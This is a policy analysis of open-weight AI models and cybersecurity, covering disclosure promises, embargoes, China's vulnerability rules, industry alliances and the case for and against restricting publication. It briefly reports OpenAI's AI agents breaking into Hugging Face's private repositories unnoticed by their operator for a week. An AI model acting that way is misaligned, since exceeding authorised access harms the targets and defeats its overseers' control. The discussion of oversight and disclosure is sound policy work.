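Reflection has stronger reasons to publish quickly, since open models are its business and it could lose customers to a competitor if it releases late. It could limit those losses by selling access to the model as a service during the delay, which would give it a financial reason to keep its promise. Its partnerships may complicate a delay. DevStyler lists Reflection as a member of Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition, which is building an open model. A government that wanted to delay a jointly built model would need to know which company could stop its publication.

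The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is a non-profit with less to lose commercially from a delay. But it publishes training data and code as well as weights, so if it held back only the weights, a well-funded group could use the rest to train a similar model. It also has fewer people than Nvidia to handle confidential reports.

The PHP Foundation is a useful comparison for Ai2. It helped run a large disclosure with one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. The team had known about the underlying problem for two years without fixing it, partly because they were not at first concerned about it. A small organisation may keep a secret as well as a large one but still not act on it reliably.

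### What Hugging Face can promise as a host

Hugging Face mainly distributes other people's models, so it can make promises that their developers cannot. It can see which accounts upload a model, keep download records and remove files that break its rules. It could also hold a model's weights until an agreed release date. But it cannot control existing copies, and a developer who dislikes a delay can publish elsewhere. Download records are also a poor guide to who will misuse a model when hundreds of thousands of people download it in a month.

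OpenAI's agents downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories in July, which is a reason for caution about giving the company a list of unpatched flaws. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly while it was still investigating, and other defenders learned from its account.

Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026. Nvidia can pay for better security, but it also publishes models and sells the chips on which most of them run. If a government asked Hugging Face to withhold a model that competed with Nvidia's Nemotron, developers would reasonably wonder whose interests the decision served. They could trust Hugging Face's neutrality more easily if an outsider reviewed such decisions.

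### What China's reporting rule requires

China's Provisions on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities came into force on 1 September 2021. Article 7 requires a company that provides hardware or software to report a flaw in its own product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The ministry's platform passes the report to a police notification centre and to the national computer emergency team. The provisions encourage people who find flaws in somebody else's product to tell the authorities, but set them no such deadline. People often describe the provisions as an order to report every flaw to the government within 48 hours, which overstates their scope.

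The provisions cover anyone in China who supplies or operates these products, or who looks for flaws in them. They apply whether or not a developer publishes its weights. Alibaba had the same duties when it kept its newest weights private, and a foreign company that supplies products in China appears to have them too.

If Z.ai's model finds a flaw in Linux, the two-day deadline does not obviously apply, because other people maintain Linux. But Z.ai may use Linux in its own products, and the authorities could treat a flaw in a component as a flaw in the product. A case from 2021 suggests that companies should not rely on a narrow reading of the rule. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud division reported a flaw in Log4j to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the software. According to Chinese media, the ministry then suspended a partnership with the division for six months because the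 division had not told the ministry promptly.

Article 9 is a more direct obstacle to joining Gold Eagle. It forbids people who find flaws from giving unpublished details of them to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's provider. Z.ai can therefore warn foreign maintainers, as it did before releasing GLM-5.3, but apparently cannot submit the same finding to an American clearinghouse.

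Z.ai and DeepSeek can still usefully promise to report flaws to maintainers, but they cannot credibly promise to keep every flaw from the Chinese government. A foreign programme that tells either company about a flaw in its own software should expect the ministry to learn of it within two days. It would be safer to let Chinese developers send findings to maintainers without telling the developers about unrepaired flaws in other people's software in return. Chinese companies also have reason to be wary of Gold Eagle, because the order that created it gave a role to the NSA, which uses software flaws for spying.

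### Whether closed developers are more reliable

Closed developers also make most of these promises voluntarily. They have more control over their models after release, but that does not make them better at keeping secrets.

| Promise | Open developer | Closed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep reported flaws secret | Able to, but others can repeat the search once the model is public | Able to |
| Share findings | Able to; outsiders can't see what it holds back | Able to; outsiders can't see what it holds back |
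| Delay a release | Able to until it publishes the weights | Able to, and can withdraw the model later |
| Trace misuse | Only on a service it runs | On its own service, if it monitors well and keeps records |

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows that a developer can have control without using it. OpenAI had the agents' records but did not connect them with the break-in until a week after it ended. An open developer would have been no better at controlling its own tests, but the case is evidence against relying on a provider's monitoring without outside checks.

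Outsiders can check some claims about open models more easily than about closed ones. If an open developer says its model cannot complete a certain attack, any laboratory with enough hardware can download the weights, test the claim, and repeat the test years later. A closed developer decides which version a tester gets and can change the model afterwards. Outsiders also cannot verify how often a closed developer catches misuse unless it shows them its records. Governments should therefore ask closed developers for more evidence about monitoring, and open developers for more evidence before release.

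### The Open Secure AI Alliance

Nvidia announced the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, days after the attack on Hugging Face became public. It began with nearly 40 companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names*, and had more than 120 member organisations by 4 August. The Linux Foundation now runs it. GitLab, which sells software development tools, announced in *Building AI security in the open* (2026) that it joined on 19 October.

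Open developers such as Nvidia, Reflection, Mistral and EleutherAI belong to the Open Secure AI Alliance, as does Hugging Face. Most members do other things, including Visa, Uber and Siemens, which joined because they need to defend their systems. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* does not list Meta, Ai2, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Moonshot as members. Meta did sign an earlier open letter supporting open-weight models, so its absence does not necessarily reflect a disagreement about them.

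The members say they will develop and share open security tools and work to repair and disclose vulnerabilities. They also call for strong safeguards, clear rules against malicious use and rigorous evaluation. But they do not promise in the announcement to test a model before publishing its weights or to delay a release. They ask governments to treat open models as defensive assets and warn against blanket restrictions. The alliance is therefore partly a lobbying group. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, came close to acknowledging this when he described the alliance as an attempt to get ahead of the debate on regulation.

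By early August the alliance's members had contributed a good deal of software. Nvidia released NOOA, a research framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and trace. Mistral published the weights of Shieldstral, a classifier for unsafe content, and Cisco released small models that help locate known vulnerabilities in code. Capital One and Visa contributed tools for finding flaws. Nvidia gives no total for the flaws members have repaired, so it is hard to tell how much these contributions have improved security. Some of the tools were existing projects that members might have published without the alliance.

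The most relevant proposal is the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE, a draft system for reporting AI incidents and near misses. It would collect reports confidentially, warn those affected and publish advice on recurring failures. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that members would have deadlines, such as 72 hours to notify customers. They would also have to preserve detailed records, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

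An open developer cannot see how its model is used locally. SAFE could partly make up for this, because the company running the model could report what went wrong. It would work best for accidents, since an attacker running a private copy would not join, and a victim might not know which model the attacker had used. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* lists SAFE as a current request for comments, so it is still a draft, and companies cannot point to it as a working commitment.

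In October a questioner at a conference in Prague asked Weatherford whether the alliance was merely symbolic and whether rivals would really share information. He said its success depended on the participants and pointed to how many there were, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026). He added that hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. The number of members shows interest but not willingness to share, and leaks would be more likely if all of them were told about unrepaired flaws.

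The alliance could speak for its members in policy debates and give a government one place to contact many of them. It cannot promise on their behalf to delay a release, because each company still decides when to publish. It also cannot speak for open developers in general while the makers of the strongest open-weight cyber models are not members.

### The Linux Foundation's older disclosure work

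An open developer with flaws to report would do better to start with the organisations that already work with software maintainers, and whose work does not depend on whether the finder publishes weights. About a month before Nvidia announced the alliance, the Linux Foundation announced Akrites specifically to help repair open-source software. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), also part of the Linux Foundation, develops security tools, teaches developers and publishes guidance on how finders and maintainers should handle a report.

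*How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) lists Akrites and the alliance among five initiatives that companies announced within a few months. There is a real need for such initiatives. OpenSSL, which maintains widely used encryption software, told Poireault that the security reports and enquiries it receives each month had risen from about nine to about 70. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools were reporting the same flaws. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF says many reports are now valid, whereas maintainers used to complain mostly about poor ones.

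An open developer that joins several of these schemes and sends its findings to each could worsen the duplication. It would help more by sending each project's findings through one route, with a tested patch. The Linux Foundation could encourage this by agreeing on a common format and a single contact for each piece of software. Akrites and OpenSSF deal with software flaws, so a government that wants to delay a model's publication would still have to negotiate with the developer.

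### Making promises checkable

A useful promise to delay a model's release specifies how long the delay will last, when it starts and a few exceptions. Outsiders cannot check a promise to "release responsibly". A developer could instead promise to wait 90 days after giving a finished model to an outside tester, and to publish sooner only if the tester agreed. Because the 90 days would start when the tester received the model, the developer could not shorten the wait by claiming that the model had been ready for months.

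The tester could publish a hash of the weights when testing begins. Once the developer released the weights, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that they had the tested model. Closed developers can't offer the public this check, because customers never receive the weights. A matching hash would not show that the tests were good, so the tester should also publish its methods and say whether it tried to retrain the model as an attacker would.

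The developer could keep a public record of when it reported each software flaw to the maintainers, when they acknowledged the report and when they released a fix. While a flaw was still secret, its entry would contain only a hash and a date. Anthropic's disclosure log and Z.ai's ledger are steps towards this. A coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center could check a sample of entries against the reports it had received, which would make it harder for the developer to exaggerate how many flaws it had reported. The coordinator still could not detect flaws that the developer had found but told nobody about.

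An embargo also needs written terms covering when it ends, what evidence would end it early and who makes that decision. GitHub's private security advisories have no field for an embargo or a disclosure date, according to the PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), so maintainers and finders have to agree on dates separately. A record of who received the details, and when, would also help trace a leak.

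People who discover a weakness in a model itself, such as a way around its safeguards, also need somewhere to report it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* explains that reporting a flaw to one developer does not speed up reports to others. With an open-weight model, every company that hosts a copy may need the warning. The original developer could promise to pass reports to known hosts within a fixed time, and the hosts could confirm that it did.

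A programme cannot check an open developer's promise to trace misuse of locally run models, because the developer has no records of that use. The programme would do better to leave that promise out of the agreement and ask for logs from the developer's own service.

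## The case for restricting open-weight models, and the case against

Promises work only with developers who are willing to make them, and a company that would rather publish straight away can refuse. The strongest open-weight cyber models come from Chinese companies over which the US government has little influence. By July 2026, some American officials were suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press. In October, the Chinese government published a draft that could also limit these models.

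The argument for restricting open-weight models on cybersecurity grounds needs four premises:

1. Some open-weight models will add serious cyber risk to what attackers can already do.
2. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's weights.
3. A legal restriction would delay attackers in getting such models.
4. The delay would be worth what it costs defenders, researchers and competition.

All four have to hold. Someone can believe open-weight models are dangerous and still oppose restricting them, because they doubt it would slow attackers or think it would hurt defenders more than attackers.

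### Whether some models add serious risk

The first premise can be true even if most open-weight models are harmless. The best evidence for it so far is GLM-5.3, which nearly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. An open-weight equivalent of the model OpenAI used to search Linux may follow in 2027.

Opponents can answer that only marginal risk matters, and that nobody has shown much of it in real attacks. Vapor Panda, for example, relied on old keys and familiar techniques. The Cato Institute rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous as misguided, and considers the harm restrictions would do to innovation and liberty a greater risk. Its article wrongly attributes the attack on Hugging Face to Claude, when the agents were OpenAI's. The mistake barely weakens its argument, because Hugging Face did defend itself with an open-weight model. But a model can help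 defenders and still add risk, so the example doesn't refute the claim that open models are inherently dangerous.

The US government considered the same question in 2024 with much less evidence. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked for public comments that February. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, suggested that growing costs and secrecy might lengthen the time open-weight models take to match the best models. In July the NTIA advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

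AISI and CAISI have since supplied much of the missing evidence about what open models can do, and these models' lag in cyber capability has apparently shrunk. There is still little evidence about how much harm published weights have caused. The first premise will probably be true of some model within a year, if it isn't already, but the case for it depends mostly on test results.

### Publication is permanent

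Hardly anyone disputes the second premise. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that companies signed to oppose restrictions on open models, concedes that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Opponents of restrictions reply that closed models aren't safe either, because someone can breach or misuse them and outsiders may not notice. This is true, but a thief who steals a closed model's weights usually has reason to keep them private, whereas publication makes them available to everyone. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that closed developers spend heavily on preventing the theft or export of their weights (CNAS, 2024). The developers would have little reason to if they thought a leak could be reversed.

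Governments have a reason to be cautious when the evidence is unclear, because published weights can't be recalled. The Commerce Department could lift its controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, but no government could have reversed a mistaken decision to let a developer publish the weights. But some uncertainty about the next model will always remain, so a government that waited for certainty would never allow a release. Restricting models can also cause irreversible harm, for example if a hospital suffers a break-in because it lacked a good defensive model.

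### Whether a rule would slow attackers down

The third premise is the weakest. Attackers get a capability from whichever source is available first, so a rule delays them only if it holds back the earliest source and the next one becomes available much later.

Suppose a closed American model reaches some level of cyber ability in month 0. A Chinese developer would publish an equally capable model in month 4 and an American open developer in month 6. Somebody would steal the closed model's weights in month 12. The months are invented, but they show how the rules interact:

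| Countries that stop publication | When attackers first get the capability | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Month 4, from the Chinese model | None |
| United States only | Month 4, from the Chinese model | None |
| China only | Month 6, from the American model | 2 months |
| Both | Month 12, through theft | 8 months |

In this example, an American rule alone would gain no time, and a Chinese rule alone would gain little. Together they would gain eight months, provided that no developer elsewhere, such as France's Mistral, published a similar model first. A country that restricts publication but protects its closed models badly may also gain less than it expects, because those models could be stolen.

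The strongest open-weight cyber models in public tests in 2026 were Chinese, so the second row is closest to what an American restriction would have done that year. An article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably couldn't slow Chinese progress and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Such a shutdown would leave attackers with the same tools and give foreign defenders fewer to choose from.

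Supporters of restriction have two reasonable replies. American open developers might take the lead, particularly if Chinese ones keep holding back cyber abilities or weights, in which case an American rule would matter. Governments can also try to lengthen the capability lag. Dario Amodei, who wrote Anthropic's July statement on open-weight models, wants to keep powerful chips from China and stop large-scale distillation, the training of a model on a rival's outputs. He says distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, stopping it would delay the Chinese model in the example beyond month 4, without any rule on publication. The length of that delay is hard to estimate because Chinese developers also improve their models in other ways.

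### What a longer wait would cost

An eight-month delay would be valuable if people used it to repair flaws and install patches. If a repair takes 90 days, extending the lag from four months to twelve would lengthen the patch window from 30 days to 270. Many of the slow organisations in ENISA's survey could probably install a patch in that time. But the delay would not help with flaws that maintainers still had not fixed when it ended.

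Defenders who depend on open-weight models would also have to wait the extra eight months. A bank in Project Glasswing would keep its early access, while a small software company that can't get into any such programme would fall further behind both the bank and any attacker with a stolen account. The delay is therefore much more likely to do more good than harm if many defenders have vetted access. A government that restricts open models without widening that access could leave many defenders worse off.

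Nvidia's letter argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Amodei doubts that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model could help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. The comparison with software is only partly convincing, because maintainers can sometimes fix a program in days. But many organisations are slow to install fixes, which gives attackers some of the same advantage.

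Restrictions would also cost companies money. Revolut, a British digital bank, moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90 percent, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models account for about 61 percent of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to different models. Restrictions would hinder independent researchers as well, because they need the weights to study a model's internal workings or to retrain it as an attacker might.

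Open-weight models also spare foreign users the risk of America cutting off their access. After the June order against Anthropic, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that America's ability to switch off its models overnight would damage the economies that build on them.

A narrow rule would avoid much of the harm of restriction. It could cover only models above a high threshold of cyber ability, and delay their publication for a fixed number of months rather than forbid it. Revolut could then keep using the models it has. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) favours tiers of openness that depend on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. But the models above the threshold are also the ones that would help defenders most. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for a temporary delay that several countries apply together, and hard to defend for a permanent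 ban by one country.

### What the companies want, and what they sell

Anthropic sells closed models and loses business when a customer like Revolut leaves. Amodei nonetheless opposes a ban on open-weight models and says Anthropic has never asked for one. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants governments to require safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and to exempt weaker models such as those from start-ups and universities.

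Anthropic would still gain from some of what Amodei proposes. Chip controls and action against distillation would hamper its Chinese competitors, and a closed developer that already tests its models would find compulsory tests easier than a small open developer would. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed developers could benefit from closer scrutiny of open-weight models. But Amodei's position on the ban goes against his company's commercial interest, which makes it more credible. His statement leaves out what should happen to an open-weight model that fails its tests. If the government could then forbid publication, his proposal would amount to a ban on that model. Otherwise, the developer could publish it anyway.

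Nvidia's letter, dated 24 July 2026, began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, IBM, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that Microsoft led the effort and that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. The longer list in Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) includes Google, Amazon, SpaceX and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

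Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out the servers, and start-ups such as Replit can buy cheaper alternatives to Claude. CrowdStrike, one of the original 25, sells protection against attacks like Vapor Panda's. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, but the number of signatures is better evidence of a shared interest than of independent agreement about risk.

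The signatories compare open weights with open-source software, whose transparency has often made it more secure. Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, similarly told Cybernews that everyone can see the flaws in an open model, so people can fix them. Those fixes protect a company that installs the new version, but they don't prevent misuse, because an attacker can keep using the old one. Weights are also harder to inspect than source code. An engineer can find an error in source code by reading it, but usually has to run a model to find out what it can do.

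OpenAI's position has changed, or is at least unclear. Axios reported on 22 July that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and within days OpenAI had signed the letter. Fortune asked whether the leading companies' support for open models was genuine. OpenAI sells closed models but has also published gpt-oss, so it has interests on both sides. Its warnings are compatible with the letter, which opposes "premature restrictions" and supports rigorous evaluation. A company could sign it and still favour compulsory tests.

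OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, proposes that governments require AI developers, deployers, users and model hosts to secure the systems they control. It also calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. The accompanying post describes a "defender's window", a limited period in which to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available. In August OpenAI had described open-weight cyber models as only a few months behind the frontier, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). OpenAI thus treats the spread of these abilities as something to prepare for. Its advice to get advanced AI to defenders quickly is sensible, but OpenAI also has a commercial interest in it, since it would bring customers to Daybreak.

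Some commentators support neither a ban nor the exemption from testing that the administration gave open-weight models in August. Tech Policy Press calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open developers, like closed ones, should have to reduce their models' foreseeable risks to acceptable levels.

### Five legal instruments

Proposals to "regulate open models" range from compulsory tests to sanctions, and bind quite different people.

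| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Required tests before release | Developers in the country, and foreign ones that do business there | Other foreign developers, stolen weights, models already published |
| Export controls on weights | Whoever holds unpublished weights in the country | Published copies, foreign developers, misuse at home |
| Duties on hosts and inference providers | Companies that distribute models or run them for customers | Private servers, hosts abroad |
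| Ban on government use of Chinese models | Agencies, and perhaps their contractors | Attackers and private companies |
| Sanctions over distillation | Named foreign developers and those who deal with them | Published copies, developers that did not distil |

Required tests have the widest support, but they don't delay anybody unless a bad result has consequences. The European Union's rules leave the decision to publish with the developer. An American version could impose a waiting period if a model scored above a threshold, but a developer with no business in the United States could ignore it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because it would be in danger too.

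Export controls are poorly suited to openly published model weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a January 2025 Biden administration rule that controlled the export of certain advanced closed weights but excluded published ones. A company could therefore need a licence to send a closed model abroad, but not to publish a similar model for anyone to download. The government rescinded the rule in May 2025.

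The June 2026 order against Anthropic used a broader idea, the "deemed export", in which giving a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explains the idea in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. Anthropic could switch its service off, but an open developer can't check the nationality of everyone who copies a file, so the same order would in effect forbid it to publish. Another article in Just Security objects that making developers identify their users would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

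Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Candidates include weights still on the developer's servers and the chips needed to train the next model. Download pages are a poor chokepoint because a single copy outside the country is enough to defeat the restriction.

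Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also rejects export controls and focuses instead on the firms that provide access to models. Requiring these firms to add safeguards could affect the many attackers who do not own the hardware to run the largest models. A company that sells access to GLM-5.3 can see what its customers ask, but one that rents out bare machines may not know that a customer is running a model. Requiring it to find out would mean inspecting every customer's private work. A narrower duty on companies that sell access to models would be easier to justify, but determined attackers would avoid it by renting machines.

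The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would generally bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research. This might protect agencies from hidden weaknesses in a foreign model or from dependence on a rival's technology, but attackers could still use these models. An agency investigating a break-in could also lose the option that Hugging Face had. Congress appears to have passed neither this bill nor the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, a separate bill on open models.

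Extending such a ban to private companies would be much harder. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) examine what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. One problem is deciding what counts as a Chinese model. The National Law Review reports that roughly 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face build on Alibaba's Qwen. If an American start-up retrains Qwen on its own data and renames it, a ban could treat the result as American and be easy to evade, or treat it as Chinese and disrupt thousands of products.

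Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, raised the possibility of sanctions over distillation after the release of Kimi K3, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. Sanctions could keep American cloud companies from hosting a developer's models and so reduce its income. The government would first have to prove where the training data came from. Developers also commonly use distillation on their own models, and Amodei and the signatories of Nvidia's letter prefer targeted measures against its abuse. Sanctions would be a poorly targeted cybersecurity measure because they would punish a developer for how it trained a model, whether or not the model could hack anything.

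### Model weights and free speech

A US law requiring a licence to publish weights would face a First Amendment challenge. Courts are especially sceptical of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before someone may speak.

The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. In the 1990s the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed a licence. He sued, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court ruled for him two to one. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. It also found that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, set no firm deadline and offered no adequate review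 by a court.

The ruling gives open developers weaker support than many people suppose. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the rehearing never took place. The majority had also relied on people's ability to read source code. Nobody can read a trillion weights that way, so a court might see them as closer to a machine than to an essay. But researchers publish weights so that colleagues can study them, and a court could regard that as communication.

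Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends First Amendment protections in any licensing system. Following *Bernstein*, these would include a published standard, a short deadline for the government's decision and a quick appeal to a judge. The June order against Anthropic, which the Commerce Department never published, would be a poor template. Compulsory testing without a power to forbid release would be easier to defend but would do less to delay attackers.

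### China's draft export controls

China's draft export rules could change the calculation about delay more than any American proposal, because they cover the developers who publish the strongest open-weight cyber models. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the draft on 16 October 2026 as Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies to a catalogue that China has kept since 2001, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Companies could not export 14 of them and would need a licence to export the other 26. The list includes 23 AI technologies.

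KSAT's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents designed for settings such as national defence. According to Ding and Anderson, it would also cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* quotes a ministry spokesperson who described technology that lets AI write and modify malicious code by itself, and warned of what non-state attackers could do with it. It is unclear whether a general model that can build exploits would count as such a tool. Chinese developers have recently cut their models' offensive skills, which suggests that some of them do not want to risk falling under the ban.

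"World-leading" models fall under the licensing rules. ChinaTalk explains that the core technology of a model, including its weights, would need a licence if the model met any one of three tests:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. No Chinese model released by 20 October had come close, and the largest had used about a fifth of that.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models passed this test, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max.
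- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as overall performance, a specialised ability, usage or safety.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule, which covers a model only if it was also trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. If that is correct, the rule might not cover a large model trained only on public text.

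The size test is a poor guide to cyber risk. None of Z.ai's models has more than 2 trillion parameters, so the test would not cover even GLM-5.3. The ranking test could cover such a model, because hacking might count as a specialised ability, but the draft names no ranking body and different rankings often disagree.

Publishing a new model for free would probably count as an export if the rules cover that model. The draft excludes technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers, so nobody would need a licence to use the published copies of Kimi K3. For new work, the spokesperson promised automatic licensing for cases involving open-source development, which would let an export go ahead once the company had registered it. ChinaTalk notes that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases.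 Running a covered model on servers abroad would also count as an export, according to The Straits Times.

If Moonshot wanted to publish the weights of a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, it would presumably register the release, receive an automatic licence and publish. The published weights would then be outside the rules. But if officials decided the model was a banned attack tool, Moonshot could not get a licence. The government would therefore have a chance to stop a release before publication, which the American rule of January 2025 did not provide for open-weight models.

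The consultation closed on 15 November, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. Ding and Anderson still described the rules as a draft two days later, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final version by early December. The announcement made registration compulsory from 16 October, while the draft was still under discussion. ChinaTalk points out that developers have a reason to publish large models before the final rules arrive.

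Observers disagree about what Beijing intends. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* treats the draft as a sign of a possible shift in China's long-standing approach. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply but is not doing so now. The promise of automatic licences supports Thorbecke's reading. If officials grant them to nearly everyone, attackers will get Chinese models about as soon as before. Even strict licensing would apply only to exports, so a group inside China, as Vapor Panda may be, could keep using models that foreign defenders could no longer download.
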